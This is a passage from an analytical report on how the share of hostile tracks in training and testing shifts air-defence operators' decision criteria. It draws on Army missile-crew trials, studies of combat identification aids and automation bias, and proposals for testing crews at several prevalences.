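| 95% hits, 5% false alarms | 68% | 0.8 | 40 |
| 99% hits, 1% false alarms | 90% | 0.2 | 9 |

The better classifier reduces both kinds of error overall, so this prediction is not a reason to choose a worse one. It does undermine the common assumption that an operator will reject a classifier's false alerts at the same rate as they reject friendly tracks when working alone. This operator correctly rejects 84% of friendly tracks alone, but an ideal operator reviewing the better classifier's alerts stops only 10% of the false ones.

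Real operators may catch even fewer errors than predicted if they stop checking a classifier that rarely fails, or more if they rely too little on a good one. The prediction would be wrong if operators caught the same share of identical planted errors with a classifier that was right 99% of the time as with one that was right 90% of the time.

### Missile crews in the New Mexico desert

In the 1980s the US Army built a simulator in which soldiers aimed real missile launchers at scaled-down jets and helicopters, and a computer worked out whether each shot would have hit. Drewfs and Barber (1990) pooled several tests from 1985 and 1986, in which crews fired at 77% of hostile jets and 39% of friendly ones, and at 81% of hostile helicopters and 23% of friendly ones.

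If firing counts as saying "target", these rates imply a d' of about 1.0 for jets and 1.6 for helicopters. Both are below the d' of 2 in the worked example, and an ideal decision depends more on prevalence when d' is lower. With a d' of 1, an operator who kept using the criterion that is ideal when 80% of tracks are hostile would flag about 800 of the 980 friendly tracks, compared with 372 at a d' of 2. But these crews identified aircraft by eye, and an operator with a good radar picture might do considerably better.

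In January 1988, ten teams with Stinger missiles faced a mix in which about 65% of the aircraft were hostile. They correctly identified 85% of hostile jets but 69% of friendly ones, and 71% of hostile helicopters but 45% of friendly ones. If the teams called every misidentified friend hostile, their criterion was about −0.3 for both kinds of aircraft. Signal detection theory predicts such a liberal criterion for this mix. However, nobody tested the teams with a different mix, and the friendly models may have been harder to recognise. The teams often misidentified two of them, the F-16 jet and the CH-3 helicopter.

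Drewfs and Barber complained that the Army's existing qualification tests didn't account for friendly aircraft or how often crews shot them. *Short Range Air Defense (SHORAD) Engagement Performance Criteria Development and Validation* (Barber, 1990) describes the 1989 trials that followed, which did include friendly aircraft. Between 70% and 77% of the aircraft in the scenario lists were hostile. When several appeared at once, the early warning directed the crew to the most threatening one. Crews got feedback only at the end of the day, so they had little chance to learn from individual mistakes. At least one army has therefore tested crews with mostly hostile aircraft, but these trials are more than 35 years old and don't show what crews train with now.

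In a newer study, *Heart rate of fire*, Biggs, Jensen and Kelly (2024) had 18 volunteers complete 32 video scenarios in the simulator that the US Marine Corps uses for rifle training. They chose 25 scenarios that called for firing, to create a strong urge to shoot. Participants shot a non-hostile person in 74 of the 409 runs in which one appeared. Like the Army trials, the study tested only one mix of scenarios, so there was no comparison.

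### What combat identification aids add

Some aids for soldiers can recognise only friends. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet et al., 2001) describes two systems that send a microwave or laser signal to a possible target. If the target returns the signal, the system identifies it as a friend. If it doesn't, the target could be an enemy, or a friend whose equipment is broken or missing.

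The probability that a silent target is an enemy depends on how many of the possible targets are hostile. Suppose that enemies never reply and that 10% of friends fail to. If 80% of possible targets are hostile, 98% of the silent ones are enemies, but if 2% are hostile, only 17% are. A soldier who learned in the first setting to treat every silent target as an enemy would be wrong about five out of six of them in the second, even though the device worked equally well in both.

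In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, people fired rifles fitted with an identification aid that was right either 60% or 100% of the time. The aid's reliability affected how many friendly targets they shot but not how many threats they missed. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands found in 2009 that people relied on a combat identification aid more appropriately when they were told how likely it was to be right. Other experiments found no benefit from this information, so displaying the probability is promising but not dependable.

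The experiment in *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* comes closest to testing the effect of target prevalence among the cases a classifier flags. Twenty-eight soldiers searched for simulated people in a virtual environment and decided whether each was hostile or friendly. An aid highlighted some of the people. It was more likely to detect hostile people in one condition and friendly people in another, so highlighted people were more likely to be hostile in the first. The soldiers' criterion for judging highlighted people varied with this bias. Soldiers therefore respond to the mix of hostile and friendly people that an aid highlights, as the prediction about training requires. The experiment doesn't show whether they would keep the same criterion after the mix changed.

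Fox and colleagues used a display that looked more like a naval radar screen. Their 29 participants followed 2, 4 or 6 hostile tracks, either alone or among several hundred friendly ones. Adding the friendly tracks lowered accuracy in following hostile ones from 88% to 83%, and accuracy in noticing that one had vanished from 96% to 80%. Hostile tracks made up less than 1% of the tracks on the crowded displays, but the experiment was not a good test of very low prevalence, because every display contained hostile tracks and participants could recognise them by colour, shape, size and speed. It measured how clutter affects attention, and reveals little about how much evidence people want before they call a track hostile.

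Nobody seems to have asked the crews whether the mix of tracks is a problem. Drzymala and colleagues had 29 Patriot soldiers rank eight difficulties of supervisory control by how much harm each could do to a mission, but the list did not include the share of hostile tracks in training. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked first. Accepting the system's recommendations without critical thought ranked seventh, although the technical specialists among the soldiers tended to worry about it more. Such rankings are weak evidence about any bias, because someone who accepts a wrong recommendation may never find out that it was wrong.

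### Would rules and teamwork prevent the errors?

Military operators work under rules that experimental participants don't have. A common one is "weapons tight", which lets crews fire only at aircraft they have identified as hostile. Johnson, Barber and Lockhart (1988), in *The Effect of Target Background and Aspect Angle on Performance*, tested Stinger teams under this rule, which required them to identify each aircraft by sight. The rule should prevent many false engagements, but crews still have to decide whether a distant shape looks hostile, and that decision has its own criterion. Johnson and colleagues also argue that waiting for visual identification keeps teams from firing at their missiles' maximum effective range.

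Procedures help more when they give the operator new evidence, such as a flight plan or an answer to a radio call, because this raises d' and makes the operator's expectations matter less. Procedures can also push people towards firing. *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification* (Greitzer and Andrews, 2008) recounts a 2003 incident in Iraq in which a Marine captain, unaware that dozens of Marines were in an area, gave two attack pilots blanket approval to strike it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, likewise treats an organisation's policies as a possible cause of over-reliance on machines, and compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis system.

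Requiring a second operator to agree before a track is flagged as hostile could be a strong safeguard. If both operators used the criterion they learned from mostly hostile training, and their errors were independent, this rule would reduce the number of friendly tracks flagged from 372 to 141 and still flag 18 of the 20 hostile ones. Crew members who share a display and a training history will tend to make the same mistakes, so the rule would help more if the second operator had other information or had trained on a different mix of tracks.

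### Unequal costs and time pressure

The worked example treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, which is rarely true in war. But the criterion has to move just as far if a miss is, say, ten times as bad as a false alarm both in training and on deployment. The ideal criterion is then lower in both settings by the same amount, and the gap between them is still 2.64. How bad each error is does affect whether an operator who fails to readjust is making a serious mistake. To justify the old criterion when 2% of tracks are hostile, a miss would have to be 196 times as bad as a false alarm. That could be true of a missile heading for a city, but hardly of a lone aircraft that might be an airliner. The relative harm of the two errors may also differ between training and deployment. In a simulator, shooting a friend loses a crew a few points, which gives crews another reason to arrive with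 a liberal criterion.

Time pressure should make expectations matter more, because an operator who leans towards "hostile" from the start has less time to collect evidence against it. Stress might add to this, but the findings conflict. In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues (2024) had 79 soldiers distinguish friends from enemies by their camouflage in virtual reality. Errors brought an electric shock in one session and a harmless vibration in the other. The threat of shock changed neither the soldiers' sensitivity nor their bias. The paper cites earlier experiments in which the same kind of threat increased both hits and false alarms. The soldiers showed signs of bodily arousal but did not report feeling worse, so the stress was probably mild compared with combat.

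### When the prior really does change

Intelligence warnings can make a more liberal criterion correct. If a warning means that 20% of tracks will be hostile instead of 2%, the ideal criterion for the operator with a d' of 2 falls from 1.95 to 0.69. If such warnings are right only half the time, the expected share of hostile tracks is 11% and the criterion should fall only to about 1.05. An operator who flags more tracks after a warning is not necessarily biased, and an investigator reviewing a mistaken engagement has to ask what the crew had good reason to expect.

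A warning can still influence operators after it stops being true. Greitzer and Andrews give the example of a pilot who is told that only enemy forces are north of a river and so fires too soon at the first vehicle there. They argue that stress strengthens such expectations, and they want training to include events that contradict trainees' assumptions. Their argument relies largely on accounts of real incidents, and they ask whether researchers should trust those accounts. None of their recommendations addresses the share of friendly targets in training, though a scenario with many friendly targets would surprise crews that expect enemies.

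Adversaries can also change the mix deliberately. They can send decoys until operators expect false alerts, or wait through a long quiet period and then attack among civilian flights. Learning the right criterion for one mix doesn't protect a crew against this. The classifier may also perform worse. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information* reports that present algorithms do poorly in complex environments that their training data don't fully capture, and that imperfect aids can increase people's false alarms. If so, the 95% and 5% in the worked example would change along with prevalence.

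Even if those rates stay the same, any probability the classifier displays becomes wrong when the mix changes, as in the example of the school cameras. If the classifier learned from data in which 80% of tracks were hostile, a track it labels "98% hostile" has only a 20% chance of being hostile where 2% of tracks are. A label of "80% hostile" means the classifier found no evidence either way. Engineers can correct the display with one subtraction in log odds, but only if they know the new mix.

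### Testing crews at more than one prevalence

An operator who has adapted to a test with mostly hostile tracks will score well on it. The operator in the worked example would classify about 89% of tracks correctly when 80% are hostile, but about 63% in the mostly friendly area with the same criterion and skill. Testers cannot detect this weakness with a single mix of tracks, so they should run each crew, together with its classifier, at several prevalences, such as 80%, 50% and 5%, and report the hit rate, false alarm rate, d' and c for each.

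Measuring d' and c separately also shows what a crew needs. If d' is low, the crew needs better sensors or more practice at recognising aircraft. If d' is stable but c doesn't change with the mix of tracks, the crew needs practice under changing conditions or a clear statement of what share of tracks are likely to be targets.

The Army's draft standards, which Barber used in the 1989 trials, improved on tests that included no friendly aircraft because they set separate pass marks for hostile and friendly aircraft. In scenarios of medium difficulty, a crew had to engage at least 80% of hostile aircraft and at most 25% of friendly ones. If 75% of aircraft are hostile, a crew that exactly meets both marks directs 91% of its engagements at enemies. If only 2% are hostile and the crew's rates stay the same, it engages 16 enemies and 245 friends for every 1,000 aircraft, so 6% of its engagements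 are at enemies. The rates would probably change, which is another reason not to assume that a false alarm rate measured with one mix of aircraft applies to another.

Mostly hostile tests also measure false alarms badly, because they include few friends. Each crew in the 1989 trials saw only five or six friendly aircraft. With five friends and a limit of 25%, a crew passes if it engages no more than one. A crew that would engage 40% of friends in the long run passes about a third of the time, and a crew that would engage exactly 25% fails more than a third of the time. A test at 5% hostile measures misses badly instead, because only 10 of every 200 tracks are enemies. Testers who use several mixes get a good estimate of each error rate from at least one mix, and can pool results across crews to estimate the rest.

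Statistics from combat are even harder to interpret. Johnson and colleagues quote a figure from the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, in which Arab forces shot down 85 aircraft with surface-to-air missiles, 45 of them their own. That 53% is not a false alarm rate because it leaves out the friendly aircraft that flew within range and returned safely. Crews who were excellent at telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones could produce the same percentage if nearly all the aircraft were friendly.

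Testers should also change the mix of hostile and friendly tracks within a session without announcing it. According to Hawley and colleagues, after the Patriot shootings the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended training on confusing scenarios with unannounced surprises. A switch from mostly hostile to mostly friendly tracks would be such a surprise. Testers could measure how long the old habit lasts by calculating the criterion separately for each stretch of tracks after the switch, pooling many crews to get enough hostile tracks. If they announced the switch to half of the crews, they would also learn whether a warning is enough to correct the habit.
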